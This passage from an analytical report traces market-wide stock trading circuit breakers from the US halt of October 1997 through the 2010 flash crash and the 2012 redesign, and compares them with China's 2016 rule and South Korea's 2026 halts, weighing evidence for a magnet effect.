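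However, the fall didn't steadily accelerate here either. The largest one-minute drops came at about 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25, and the pace eased just before 3:30. The firms couldn't separate the effect of the approaching trigger from the general alarm on a day when the market was already down almost 5 percent.

The control day, 23 October, doesn't solve this problem, because prices fell much less that day and never came near a trigger. Comparing the two days therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of a much bigger fall. A better comparison would be a day with an equally bad afternoon and no trigger in reach. October 1989 comes closest. The Dow then lost about 6 percent in 90 minutes, or roughly 0.07 percent a minute, without touching a trigger, though it ended the day fairly close to one. Prices can evidently fall at something like the speed of 27 October without a halt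 accelerating the decline. There may still have been a magnet effect in 1997, but nobody can say how large it was. SEC staff also concluded that a single event could not settle the question.

Some of the largest sellers seem to have ignored the triggers. Several brokerage firms that were trading baskets of stocks according to computer models told SEC staff that their models did not account for a possible halt and that they had no time to add it that afternoon. This evidence comes from the market's first such halt, after which firms could prepare for another.

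### The order book during the halt

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, looked for the magnet effect in traders' orders. They used New York Stock Exchange records for 100 stocks to reconstruct the order book, the list of limit orders waiting to trade. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Limit orders to buy below the current price can slow a fall, because sellers in a hurry can trade against them. A market order trades at once at the best price available. For comparison, they also examined two ordinary periods, in July and September 1997.

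Their test uses the Dow's two approaches to the first trigger. They compared the half hour ending at 1:59, when the Dow turned back, and the half hour ending at 2:36, when it didn't, with the half hour from 12:59 to 1:29, when it was still some way from the trigger. A magnet effect should appear in both later periods but not in the earlier one. This is better than a comparison with a different day because all three half hours are from the same bad afternoon.

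Market orders to sell became more frequent in the last nine minutes of the two later periods. But there was a similar burst in the earlier period, and some of the largest orders came then, so falling prices could explain much of the selling. The difference was clearer among buyers, who cancelled unusually large orders in the last nine minutes before each approach to the trigger but not in the earlier period. If the trigger had an effect, it probably came more from buyers cancelling orders than from sellers selling more, which agrees with what the firms told SEC staff. Some of those buyers may only have been moving their orders to lower prices.

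Goldstein and Kavajecz left the second halt out of this test because it depended on the first and, unlike the first, ended the trading day. Their results therefore don't cover the 24 minutes in which a magnet effect is most likely.

They also checked whether buyers used the first halt to come back, a hope expressed in the Brady report. Few did, and the half hour produced no visible gain in liquidity. The exchange kept accepting orders while trading was stopped, but traders cancelled more limit orders than they placed. At the start of the halt, four of the 100 stocks had no buy limit orders, and by the end 15 had none. However, the cancelled buy orders were mostly far below the market price, while the new ones were closer to it. Many traders may also not have known they could send orders during a halt, since there had never been one before.

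Limit orders were scarcest on Tuesday. The average gap between the best buy and sell limit orders was 75 cents on Monday, $2.90 on Tuesday and 57 cents on Wednesday. Many limit orders expire at the end of the day, and traders whose orders expired at Monday's close didn't replace them on Tuesday morning. Investors saw little of this shortage in the quoted prices, because specialists and floor brokers quoted prices inside that gap and kept the quoted spread at about 25 cents. The lack of sell limit orders may help explain why prices rose so fast once buyers appeared.

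Goldstein and Kavajecz couldn't tell whether traders stayed away on Tuesday because of the fall itself or because of the closure and the fear of another closure. If the closure was responsible, it delayed a shortage of liquidity instead of resolving it. Choosing between the two explanations would require similarly detailed order records from a comparable fall that ended in a normal close.

### The official verdict

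Planned halts were supposed to replace the ad hoc halts that occur when a market is breaking down, which wasn't happening on 27 October. The Working Group's staff wrote that there was "no prudential need" for the halts. Brokerage firms had no serious shortage of cash, and most order systems kept up with the volume. The problems that did occur didn't resemble the failures of 1987. Several of the newer electronic trading networks had outages over the two days, one of them withdrew its quotes from Nasdaq for lack of capacity, and some customers of online brokers couldn't reach their accounts on Tuesday.

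The traders interviewed by SEC staff agreed that 350 points was too small a fall to stop the market and that a 7 percent fall should not have closed it early. Many of them disliked halts in general, which is unsurprising for people who trade for a living. But officials at the same firms who managed risk or dealt with small investors mostly supported halts as a useful time-out, and they too wanted higher triggers. Their agreement makes the case for higher triggers more persuasive than the traders' opinion alone would.

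SEC staff judged the first halt harmless but of little use. The early close did more damage, although most of the examples are small or hypothetical. One firm lost more than $1 million because it couldn't close out an option position. Many firms could have had the same problem if large numbers of options had expired that day. Brokers were unsure what to do with customer orders still unfilled at 3:30, and most filled them on Tuesday. Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, added that mutual funds need a closing price to value their shares.

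Several traders also blamed the early close for the falls abroad. SEC staff thought it might have contributed, but noted that foreign markets had also dropped sharply after the US falls of 1987 and 1989, when New York closed at the normal time.

The rule's most obvious fault was that its triggers were too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, so a halt meant for a historic crash could by then be expected every few years.

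The Dow's long rise had also brought the two triggers closer together in percentage terms. The gap between them was 150 points in 1988, or 7 percent of the Dow, and 200 points in October 1997, or 2.6 percent. Because a market that has just dropped 4.5 percent can easily drop another 2.6 percent, the narrower gap helps to explain why traders spent the first halt expecting the second. The staff reports didn't list it as a separate fault.

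Finally, the second halt always lasted one hour, so if it began after 3:00 p.m., it ended the trading day. Anyone who needed to trade before the close therefore had a reason to hurry, while buyers had a reason to wait until morning. This made the second trigger a more serious threat than the first, even though the market was still functioning.

### The rule of 1998

The exchanges and regulators met on 21 November 1997 and broadly agreed on triggers of 10 and 20 percent. Working out the details took longer, and the existing rule was due to expire at the end of January, so the SEC approved temporary changes. FINRA's *SEC Approves Temporary Changes To NYSE Circuit Breaker/Trading Halt Rules* (1998) set them out for brokers. From 1 February, a 350-point fall at 3:00 p.m. or later would no longer halt trading. A 550-point fall between 2:00 and 3:00 would halt trading for 30 minutes instead of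 an hour, leaving time to reopen. A 550-point fall at 3:00 or later would still close the market for the day.

The stopgap would have changed nothing on 27 October. The Dow reached the first trigger before 3:00 and the second afterward, so the market would still have halted at 2:36 and closed at 3:30.

On 29 January 1998, SEC chairman Levitt told a Senate subcommittee that triggers of 10 and 20 percent would have been reached in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. The New York exchange's board was to vote on 5 February, and Levitt said that if it didn't raise the triggers substantially, the SEC would consult the CFTC about stepping in. The two agencies had urged the exchanges for years to find a consensus, but the October halt and the anger that followed got the matter settled in under six months.

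The hardest question was how to handle a steep fall late in the day. The SEC wanted the market to close normally whenever possible, so that investors could count on trading until 4:00. The exchanges replied that an orderly reopening might be impossible after a fall of 20 percent. They compromised on a third trigger at 30 percent. The SEC (1998) approved the compromise on 9 April, and it took effect on 15 April.

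| Fall in the Dow from the previous close | Time of the fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Before 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| 10 percent | 2:00 p.m. to before 2:30 p.m. | 30-minute halt |
| 10 percent | 2:30 p.m. or later | No halt |
| 20 percent | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two-hour halt |
| 20 percent | 1:00 p.m. to before 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| 20 percent | 2:00 p.m. or later | Market closes for the day |
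| 30 percent | Any time | Market closes for the day |

Under this rule the market would have traded all day on 27 October, since a 7 percent fall was too small to trigger a halt. The gap between the first two triggers was now 10 percentage points. A 10 percent fall could no longer end the day, however late it came. A 20 percent fall after 2:00 p.m. still could, so there was still an incentive to trade before an early close, but at a level of decline that the Dow had reached only once in a single day. SEC staff justified the 30 percent trigger by reasoning that the markets might be unable to continue after such a fall in any case.

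To stop the triggers from drifting again, the New York exchange would convert the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close over the previous month. The triggers could still drift between resets, but much less than they had since 1988. If the average was 9,000, the 10 percent trigger would be 900 points for the next three months, which would be a 9 percent fall if the Dow rose to 10,000.

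One mismatch remained between New York and Chicago. The CME barred S&P 500 futures from falling more than 20 percent in a day, whereas stocks could keep trading until they were down 30 percent if the fall came early enough. Between those two limits, a fund could sell stocks but might be unable to hedge with futures, the kind of split between markets that the Brady report had called for an end to. The regulators noted the difference and urged the CME to reconsider a related limit on the payments its traders would owe each other, but they judged the rules close enough and approved them.

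According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the market-wide rule took effect on only one day before 2020, 27 October 1997. The 1998 thresholds never triggered a trading halt.

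## The 2010 flash crash and the redesign that followed

On Thursday 6 May 2010 the Dow fell to 9.2 percent below its previous close, then recovered about two-thirds of the loss by the end of the day. The steepest part of the fall and most of the rebound took about 20 minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading, because the first trigger under the 1998 rule was 10 percent. A 10 percent fall would not have halted trading either, since the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began minutes later. The flash crash, as it became known, led regulators to approve the present levels of 7, 13 and 20 percent two years later.

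### Twenty minutes in May

Fear that Greece would default had pushed prices down since the morning, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow stood at 10,712, down about 1.4 percent. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main indexes each fell more than 5 percent in the five minutes after 2:40 and regained more than 5 percent in the next ten. The Dow reached its low of 9,872.57 between 2:45 and 2:47, was back at 10,232 by 2:50, and closed at 10,520.32.

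At 2:32, a mutual fund group had begun selling futures to protect the stocks it owned. It planned to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, the most heavily traded version of the contract, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a computer program set to account for 9 percent of recent trading volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the agencies' final report, points out that this design was flawed because the program's own selling raised the volume, which made it sell faster. Portfolio insurance had produced a similar loop in 1987, though falling prices triggered the selling rather than rising volume.

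Other investors were selling too. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the final report. Investors of the fund's kind, who trade to change their holdings rather than to profit from price moves over the next few seconds, had together sold 80,000 contracts and bought 50,000. That left short-term traders to absorb about 30,000 contracts, just as some of the most active ones were pulling back.

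Most stocks fell roughly in line with the indexes, and 86 percent of US-listed securities never fell 10 percent below their 2:40 price. But Procter & Gamble lost 36 percent in seven minutes, and about 200 securities traded at almost nothing, some at one cent. Those prices came from stub quotes, offers to buy at a penny or so that market makers posted only because exchange rules required them to quote a price at all times. Once the real buyers had gone, an order to sell at the best available price could go through at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price.

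Uncoordinated pauses may have made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in a stock when its price moved too fast, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed. In 1988, the Brady report had warned about this kind of mismatch between markets. Some people told CFTC and SEC staff that the slowdown had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others said it had attracted buyers to New York. The staff had not determined which view was right when they wrote their report.

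### The five-second pause in Chicago

Trading did stop in one important market, the E-mini, at 2:45:28, when the CME's computers paused it for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic pauses trading when the waiting stop orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. In the half second before the pause, sales of just 1,100 contracts had lowered the price by 12.75 points.

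The price rose when trading resumed. According to FOW's account of the final report, selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the futures began to recover, followed by the main fund tracking the S&P 500. CME Group (2010) gave its safeguard more credit, describing the pause as "ultimately leading to the market rally".

The best evidence for that claim is that the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market, so the rebound didn't depend on the largest seller stopping. But this was only one pause, and the futures had by then lost about 9 percent since the previous day, so buyers might have come in at that price anyway. Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times during the autumn 2008 financial crisis. A better test would compare all those pauses with equally sharp falls that had no pause.

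The pause did not protect individual stocks, at least not immediately. Procter & Gamble hit its low at 2:47:15, nearly two minutes after it.

Within days of the crash, the two agencies had set up the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues. Its eight members included David Ruder, who as SEC chairman had at first opposed automatic market-wide limits after the 1987 crash. The committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) said the pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would have been enough if bad news had caused the fall. Only computers can respond in five seconds, and on 6 May many trading firms' systems had shut down until senior staff could check them and switch them back on. If the first pause failed to bring in buyers, the CME's system would apply another with wider limits, and the committee feared a cascade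 of pauses with no human involved. It asked the CFTC and the futures exchanges to consider a second, longer pause.

### What the present rule would have done that afternoon

The S&P 500 bottomed at 1,065.79, about 8.6 percent below its previous close. Under today's levels, a Level 1 halt would have begun at around 2:45 and lasted until about 3:00. The halt would have achieved little for the index as a whole, because the market recovered much of its loss by then without one.

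In individual stocks, about 102,000 trades took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at more than 10 percent below the 2:40 price, and many of the trades against stub quotes came after 2:45. A halt would probably have prevented a good share of these trades. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, reports a consensus that it would have been better for the circuit breaker to halt the market. That seems right for the stocks that collapsed, but much less obviously so for the indexes.

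Trading would have halted on 6 May only with both a 7 percent trigger and a later cut-off. The old 2:30 cut-off would have prevented a halt even with the lower trigger. Moving the cut-off alone would not have been enough, because the Dow fell by less than the 10 percent then required.

### Single stocks first

Regulators dealt with single stocks before they dealt with the whole market. In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock for at least five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and by June 2011 they had extended this to all exchange-listed stocks. Because the pauses began only after a trade at the extreme price, a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced the pauses, prevents such trades. The SEC also banned stub quotes.

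The market-wide rule took longer. The exchanges filed their proposals in 2011, and the SEC approved them on 31 May 2012, the same day it approved Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives 4 February 2013 as the start date for the new market-wide levels and 8 April 2013 for the first single-stock bands.

### The redesign, setting by setting

The redesign changed the reference index from the Dow to the S&P 500, which is broader and harder for one stock to distort. On 6 May, four of the 30 Dow stocks had fallen more than 10 percent from their 2:40 prices, with Procter & Gamble falling by far the most. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee also said that using the S&P 500 would make halts easier to coordinate, because the main futures contract and the most popular index fund both follow it.

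The redesign lowered the triggers from 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012), a law-firm memo by a former SEC commissioner and colleagues, explains the change as a way to make the system more effective in high-speed markets, but this doesn't explain why these three levels were chosen over other lower ones.

The new rules calculate the triggers daily from the previous close instead of quarterly, which keeps the percentages fixed. Under the quarterly reset, the percentage fall needed for a halt could still drift. If the Dow averaged 10,000 before the quarter began, the 10 percent trigger was 1,000 points. If the Dow then sank to 8,000, a halt would need a one-day fall of 12.5 percent. A halt would therefore have been harder to trigger during a slump, when it was most likely to be needed.

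Halts at the first two levels now last 15 minutes. Previously, the first halt lasted an hour, or 30 minutes if it began after 2:00 p.m., and the second lasted one or two hours. The old lengths partly reflected how long the New York exchange had once needed to reopen its stocks by hand. The advisory committee worried that such long halts could add to uncertainty in an electronic market and suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes. White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility* describes 15 minutes as enough for traders to judge the decline and decide on their orders, with less disruption than before. The exact figure doesn't seem to come from a trial or calculation. Connault remarks that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the time is for people, and that traders can best judge whether it helps.

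The exchanges moved the latest time for a first-level halt from 2:30 to 3:25 p.m. The obvious reason is the flash crash, which happened after the old cutoff. The shorter halt made the change possible, because an hour's halt starting at 3:25 would have run past the close. The advisory committee had suggested 3:30.

Finally, each of the first two levels can now halt the market only once a day. This limit is probably meant to prevent repeated halts when the index hovers around a 7 percent decline. But it also means that after a halt at 7 percent, the index can fall to 13 percent without triggering another market-wide halt.

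The 2012 rule shortened the milder halts but also let a smaller fall close the market for the day. Under the 1998 rule, a 20 percent fall at 11 a.m. would have stopped trading for two hours, and only a 30 percent fall would have closed the market for the day at that hour. Now a 20 percent fall closes the market whenever it happens. The 30 percent trigger had been a compromise between the SEC, which wanted to avoid early closes, and the exchanges. The 2012 rule moved much closer to the exchanges' position.

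### Whether many small pauses should add up to a big one

Before approving the proposals, the SEC opened formal proceedings on whether to reject them, which brought a second round of comment letters. SEC's *Comments on C2 Options Exchange Rulemaking* lists the main trade body for securities firms and the CME in both rounds. The hedge funds' association and James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, wrote in the first round.

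The MWCB Working Group recounts that the SEC asked whether the whole market should halt once enough individual stocks had paused, regardless of how the index moved. One commenter said the index might be hard to calculate if many of its stocks were not trading.

To illustrate the commenter's worry, suppose stocks making up 30 percent of the index have paused at 4 percent down, while the rest have gone on falling to 8 percent down. The index is then down 6.8 percent, which is short of the 7 percent needed for a halt, though the paused stocks would probably be lower too if they were trading. Something similar happened on the morning of 19 October 1987, when the published indexes were too high because they used Friday's prices for stocks that had not yet opened.

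The flash crash also supports the case for basing market-wide halts on the number of individual stocks paused. By about 2:45 p.m., more than 200 securities had lost at least half their 2:00 value, but the Dow had not fallen far enough to trigger a halt. A rule based on the number of stocks in trouble would have detected a breakdown that the index understated.

The main argument against basing a market-wide halt on single-stock pauses is that single stocks pause for many reasons. They pause when they rise as well as when they fall, and in the early days they paused because of typing errors. A batch of unrelated mistakes could therefore have halted trading across a calm market. Traders would also find it much harder to tell how close a halt was, and the advisory committee had named the lack of clear stopping points as one reason traders withdraw in a crisis.

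Under the final rule, only a decline in the index triggers a market-wide halt. In 2021 the Working Group left open whether pauses in individual stocks should also trigger one, because very few stocks had paused before the halts of March 2020. It accepted that a future wave of pauses might revive the question.

### Where 7, 13 and 20 came from

| Rule | Measured by | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger | Length of first halt |
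|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow, fixed points | 12 percent | 19 percent | None | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow, fixed points | 5.4 percent when proposed, 4.5 percent by 27 October | 8.5 percent when proposed, 7.1 percent by 27 October | None | 30 minutes |
| April 1998 | Dow, percentages reset each quarter | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent | 1 hour, or 30 minutes after 2:00 p.m. |
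| 2013 | S&P 500, percentages reset each day | 7 percent | 13 percent | 20 percent | 15 minutes |

The exchanges' own explanation, given by the MWCB Working Group, is that the industry decided "in effect, to split the difference" after a 4.5 percent trigger had proved too low in 1997 and a 10 percent trigger too high in 2010. The midpoint of 4.5 and 10 is a little over 7, and the midpoint of the second triggers of 1997 and 1998 is between 13 and 14. The new levels of 7, 13 and 20 percent are also two-thirds of the old 10, 20 and 30, rounded to whole numbers. That may be a coincidence, but it looks more like someone scaled down the old rule than made three separate judgements about when a market stops working.

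Splitting the difference also gives a lot of weight to a number that nobody had chosen. In the 1990s the triggers shrank as percentages only because the Dow kept rising. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points, then about 5.4 percent, which they considered appropriate for a brief halt, but by October the Dow's further rise had cut it to 4.5 percent. These events don't support the Working Group's description of a pendulum that has swung between wide and narrow triggers since 1988, or its statement that the original 12 and 19 percent were "deemed to be too high". The 2012 rule was the first change that lowered the triggers on purpose.

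Nazareth reports that the SEC found the S&P 500 would have reached the new first trigger 13 times since 1962, or about once every four years. One of the complaints against the 1997 trigger was that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, or about once every five years. By this measure, the new trigger was no rarer than the one regulators had rejected as too low. However, the two counts use different indexes and periods, and the turmoil of 2008 probably accounts for many of the 13.

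A needless halt had become less disruptive. In 1997 the second trigger was close behind the first and could end the trading day. Now an unnecessary Level 1 halt stops trading for 15 minutes, and the market has to fall almost as far again before the next one. The lower percentages are therefore much easier to defend together with the shorter halts than alone.

Past falls can be used to estimate how often a given threshold would halt trading, but not whether the market needs a halt at that threshold. Testing the need for a halt would require measuring how liquidity changes as the index drops and looking for the level at which buyers disappear. The episodes so far suggest there may be no such level. In October 1989 and October 1997 the market lost about 7 percent and kept working reasonably well, whereas on 6 May 2010 it broke down because it lost more than 5 percent in five minutes. The speed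 of a fall seems to matter at least as much as its size, but the market-wide trigger levels do not depend on speed.

The advisory committee asked the agencies to reconsider the percentages but made no recommendation on them. It wanted the agencies to take account of high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and of the new single-stock pauses. Fast trading can leave a market without buyers after a smaller fall, which favours lower triggers, but single-stock limits already deal with much of what went wrong in the flash crash, which makes lower triggers less necessary.

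The levels were a compromise, but they could still work because traders need to know the levels in advance more than they need them to be exactly right. The Working Group conceded that "surgical precision" was out of reach. The SEC approved the levels as a one-year pilot, presumably to learn from experience, but no market-wide halt occurred for seven years. The exchanges kept the pilot going, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) made it permanent in March 2022.

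In 2016 a subcommittee of the Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee tried to undo the compromise. It recommended moving the first trigger back to about 10 percent because it thought circuit breakers often act "as a magnet rather than a cushion". The subcommittee had no American halts under the new rule to study, and its evidence came from China. The Working Group later rejected the recommendation because of evidence from the March 2020 halts.

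## Tiered halts in China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. It halted trading on two of them, and both times the market closed for the day within minutes of reopening. South Korea's breaker halted its main stock market on 11 days between March and early November 2026 but did not close the market early on any of them. Both countries followed the American pattern of tiers measured from the previous close, so comparing them helps show which settings matter.

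### Four days in January

In the summer of 2015 the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent in three months. The China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for public comment on a circuit breaker that September and put one into force on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 moved 5 percent from its previous close, trading in stocks and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading would stop for the rest of the day. Unlike the US rule, this one covered rises as well as falls.

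The Chinese market opens at 9:30 a.m., breaks for lunch from 11:30 to 1:00 and closes at 3:00 p.m. On Monday 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m., and trading halted. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent, and the market closed at 1:33. These times come from Jian, Zhu and colleagues' study of index futures prices during the episode, *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

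Tuesday and Wednesday passed without a halt. On Thursday 7 January the index was down 5 percent by 9:42 a.m. and 7 percent by 9:58, about a minute after the market reopened from a halt. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) point out in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the whole session lasted about half an hour and that the halt took up half of it. Investors had some 13 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the rule the same day, with effect from Friday. The market lost more than 10 percent in the four days the rule was in force.

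### Trading near the triggers

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second trades and quotes for CSI 300 futures. Their data cover the last ten trading days before the rule and the four days under it, from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016. They tested whether further price falls, ordinary volatility and price jumps (sudden moves too large to count as ordinary fluctuation) became more likely or more pronounced as the index neared a trigger.

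The first two barely changed, but jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. This result held after they controlled for liquidity, volatility and the latest price change, and it fits the uneven falls of October 1997. A test for only a steadily accelerating fall could miss a magnet effect that occurs through sudden jumps.

More traders also wanted to trade immediately as a halt drew near, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. In New York in 1997, the clearest change was among buyers, who cancelled large orders. In China, the evidence suggests it was among sellers, who became more impatient. Either change leaves too few buyers for those who want to sell immediately.

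Unlike the 1997 research, the study also includes a comparison with a bad market in which there was no trigger. The CSI 300 had made a move large enough to have caused a halt before the rule existed, and in that period being close to the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps. This is the best single piece of evidence that the Chinese triggers themselves changed behaviour.

The evidence is still thin because the index approached its triggers on only two days, and minutes of trading on the same morning or afternoon are not independent tests. Finding a significant effect in one period and an insignificant one in another also does not prove that the effects differ, since the second estimate may be less precise.

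Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied price discovery (the process by which trading brings prices into line with news), volatility and traders' behaviour on the two halt days. They also examined how disturbances spread between A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. They concluded that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility and speculation. Unequal information among traders and a shortage of liquidity influenced the magnet effect near the triggers.

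Their finding on price discovery counts against the halts, because prices took longer to reach the right level. But if the halts delayed a fall, at least part of that fall would have happened without them.

### Why the market closed so quickly

It is hard to fully accept Jian and colleagues' argument that no major economic shock or announcement accompanied the falls, which would make the new rule the most likely main cause. On 4 January a survey showed Chinese factory activity shrinking for the tenth month in a row. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire that Friday, and on Thursday morning the central bank set an unexpectedly low reference rate for the yuan. Prices also kept falling after the rule was removed, and the Shanghai Composite, the best-known Chinese index, lost more than a fifth of its value over January.

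Bad news probably explains much of the week's decline. It is a weaker explanation for why the market had to close twice, because under a different rule the same decline could have happened over a full trading day.

The most obvious fault is the spacing of the triggers. The second was only two percentage points below the first, and a single burst of selling can move a nervous market that far. The gap was too small with or without a magnet effect. If sellers rushed to trade before the closure, they could easily push the index down the remaining two points. If nobody rushed and sell orders piled up during the halt, an ordinary reopening could still carry the index from one trigger to the other, which may be what happened in that one minute on 7 January. The designers had limited room to space the triggers further apart, because price limits already stopped most Chinese stocks from moving more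 than 10 percent in a day, so the index could hardly fall much further than that.

It also mattered that a 7 percent fall closed the market instead of bringing another 15-minute pause. After a pause, an investor who missed the chance to sell could have sold a little later. The prospect of a closure gave sellers a reason to hurry and buyers a reason to wait, as the second US trigger had in October 1997.

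Chinese prices were also volatile. American regulators wanted a trigger to mark a rare event, but a 5 percent fall was not rare in China after the 2015 crash. This volatility explains why the first trigger went off so soon. It also made the narrow gap between the 5 and 7 percent triggers a bigger problem, because the market often moved two points.

Wang and colleagues stress that individual investors dominate trading in China. Such investors may be quicker to panic or copy each other, and on 4 January none of them had seen a market-wide halt before. But the firms that reported a strong magnet effect in 1997 were professionals, so small investors may intensify a rush to sell, though such a rush evidently doesn't require them.

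Four days of data are too few to tell precisely how much each cause contributed. I think news was the main cause of the fall and the nearby closing trigger was the main cause of the shutdowns, while volatility made both triggers easier to reach.

### The suggestion to raise Level 1

The American advisory subcommittee relied mainly on the failure in China when it recommended in 2016 that Level 1 move back to about 10 percent. If triggers attract selling, a trigger at a larger decline should do so less often, and a market that falls 7 or 8 percent could stop falling without a halt.

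Jian and colleagues found jumps near the Chinese triggers, which lends this some support. But the analogy is loose because the American rule lacks the worst features of the Chinese one. The American levels are at least six percentage points apart, and only the last closes the market for the day.

Raising Level 1 alone would also have moved the US rule closer to the Chinese one by narrowing the gap between the first two levels from six percentage points to three, with Level 2 still at 13 percent. A reform guided by the Chinese experience would have started with the spacing and with what the later tiers do, and the US settings were already generous on both.

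### South Korea's wider tiers

The Korean rule is similar to the US rule. It tracks the KOSPI, the index of South Korea's main stock market. Its tiers are at falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent from the previous close, according to the Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*. Each of the first two tiers halts trading for 20 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. The halts also apply to futures and options linked to the stock market. Each tier can take effect only once a day, and the first two do not apply in the last 40 minutes of trading.

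Two conditions make the Korean tiers a little harder to trigger. The fall must last for one minute, whereas a single reading of the S&P 500 is enough in the United States. The index must also fall a further 1 percent from the point where the previous tier took effect. For example, if the KOSPI closes at 5,000 and falls so fast the next day that the first halt begins at 4,275, it is already down 14.5 percent. A 15 percent fall would put the index at 4,250, but the second halt could begin only at about 4,232.

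During a halt at either of the first two tiers, investors can cancel orders but not place new ones. Trading then resumes with a 10-minute auction, according to the broker moomoo, so continuous trading stops for about half an hour in all.

South Korea also has a milder measure, which pauses computer-driven trading of baskets of stocks for five minutes while other trading continues. Like a similar old New York rule, it is called a "sidecar". It begins when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 leading stocks, have been up or down 5 percent for at least a minute.

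### Eleven halts in eight months

The KOSPI breaker had been triggered six times before 2026. That year it was triggered eleven times, on 4 and 9 March, 8, 23 and 26 June, 7, 13, 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. Yoon (2026), writing for the news site iNews24, also counts the November halt as the eleventh of the year. The news agency Yonhap called it the tenth in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), but its running count went from seven on 13 July to eight on 29 July, omitting the halt on 28 July.

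All 11 were first-tier halts, each on a different day. No day reached the second tier.

Conflict between the United States and Iran contributed to the falls in March and on 13 July. From June, much of the selling came from doubts about spending on artificial intelligence, which had driven up the shares of the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. The November fall followed US midterm elections that investors expected to slow the building of data centres.

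On 15 October the KOSPI opened 5.6 percent down. A sidecar paused computer-driven trading at 9:08 a.m., but the fall later passed 8 percent and triggered a 20-minute halt. Trading on KOSDAQ, the smaller market for technology companies, also halted. Selling picked up again in the afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026), but the KOSPI finished slightly above the level that had triggered the halt.

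On 6 November the halt came three and a half minutes after the 9:00 opening. The index fell as much as 8.78 percent that day but recovered almost a third of that loss by the close, according to the newspaper Financial News (2026).

| Day of halt | KOSPI at the close | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 7,656, down 4.9 percent | 6,871 when the next halt began, on 13 July |
| 13 July | Down almost 9 percent | 6,214 when the next halt began, on 28 July |
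| 15 October | 5,554, down 7.6 percent | 5,894 on the morning of 28 October |
| 6 November | 5,060, down 6.0 percent | 4,211 on the morning of 23 November |

The index closed less than 8 percent down on three of these four days and more than 8 percent down on 13 July. These closes are weak evidence of whether the halts helped, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. Even so, the afternoon of 13 July looks quite unlike the trading in China, because traders mostly did not rush to sell after the halt. The index was 8.08 percent down when the halt began at 1:28 p.m. and 8.36 percent down at 2:23, when trading had resumed, according to NewsTomato (2026).

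Prices over the following weeks are an even poorer guide. By 22 June the KOSPI stood about 70 percent above its level at the first halt in March. It then lost more than half its value by 23 November. Halts occurred both before the rise and during the fall, but they exist to protect liquidity, so neither price move shows whether they worked. Assessing them properly would require records of spreads and waiting orders before and after each halt, like those researchers used for October 1997.

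### The argument over sidecars

Officials have commented mainly on the sidecar rather than the full halts. By late July critics were calling for its abolition, but the Korea Exchange rejected the idea. The exchange said the sidecar exists to stop sudden shocks from passing between the futures and stock markets, Park (2026) reported for the news site Newsway. That aim is narrower than stopping a slide in prices, and the exchange's statement doesn't settle whether the sidecar achieves it.

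Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that critics suspect a magnet effect near the 5 percent trigger. They note that on 28 and 29 July prices kept falling after a sidecar until the full circuit breaker halted trading.

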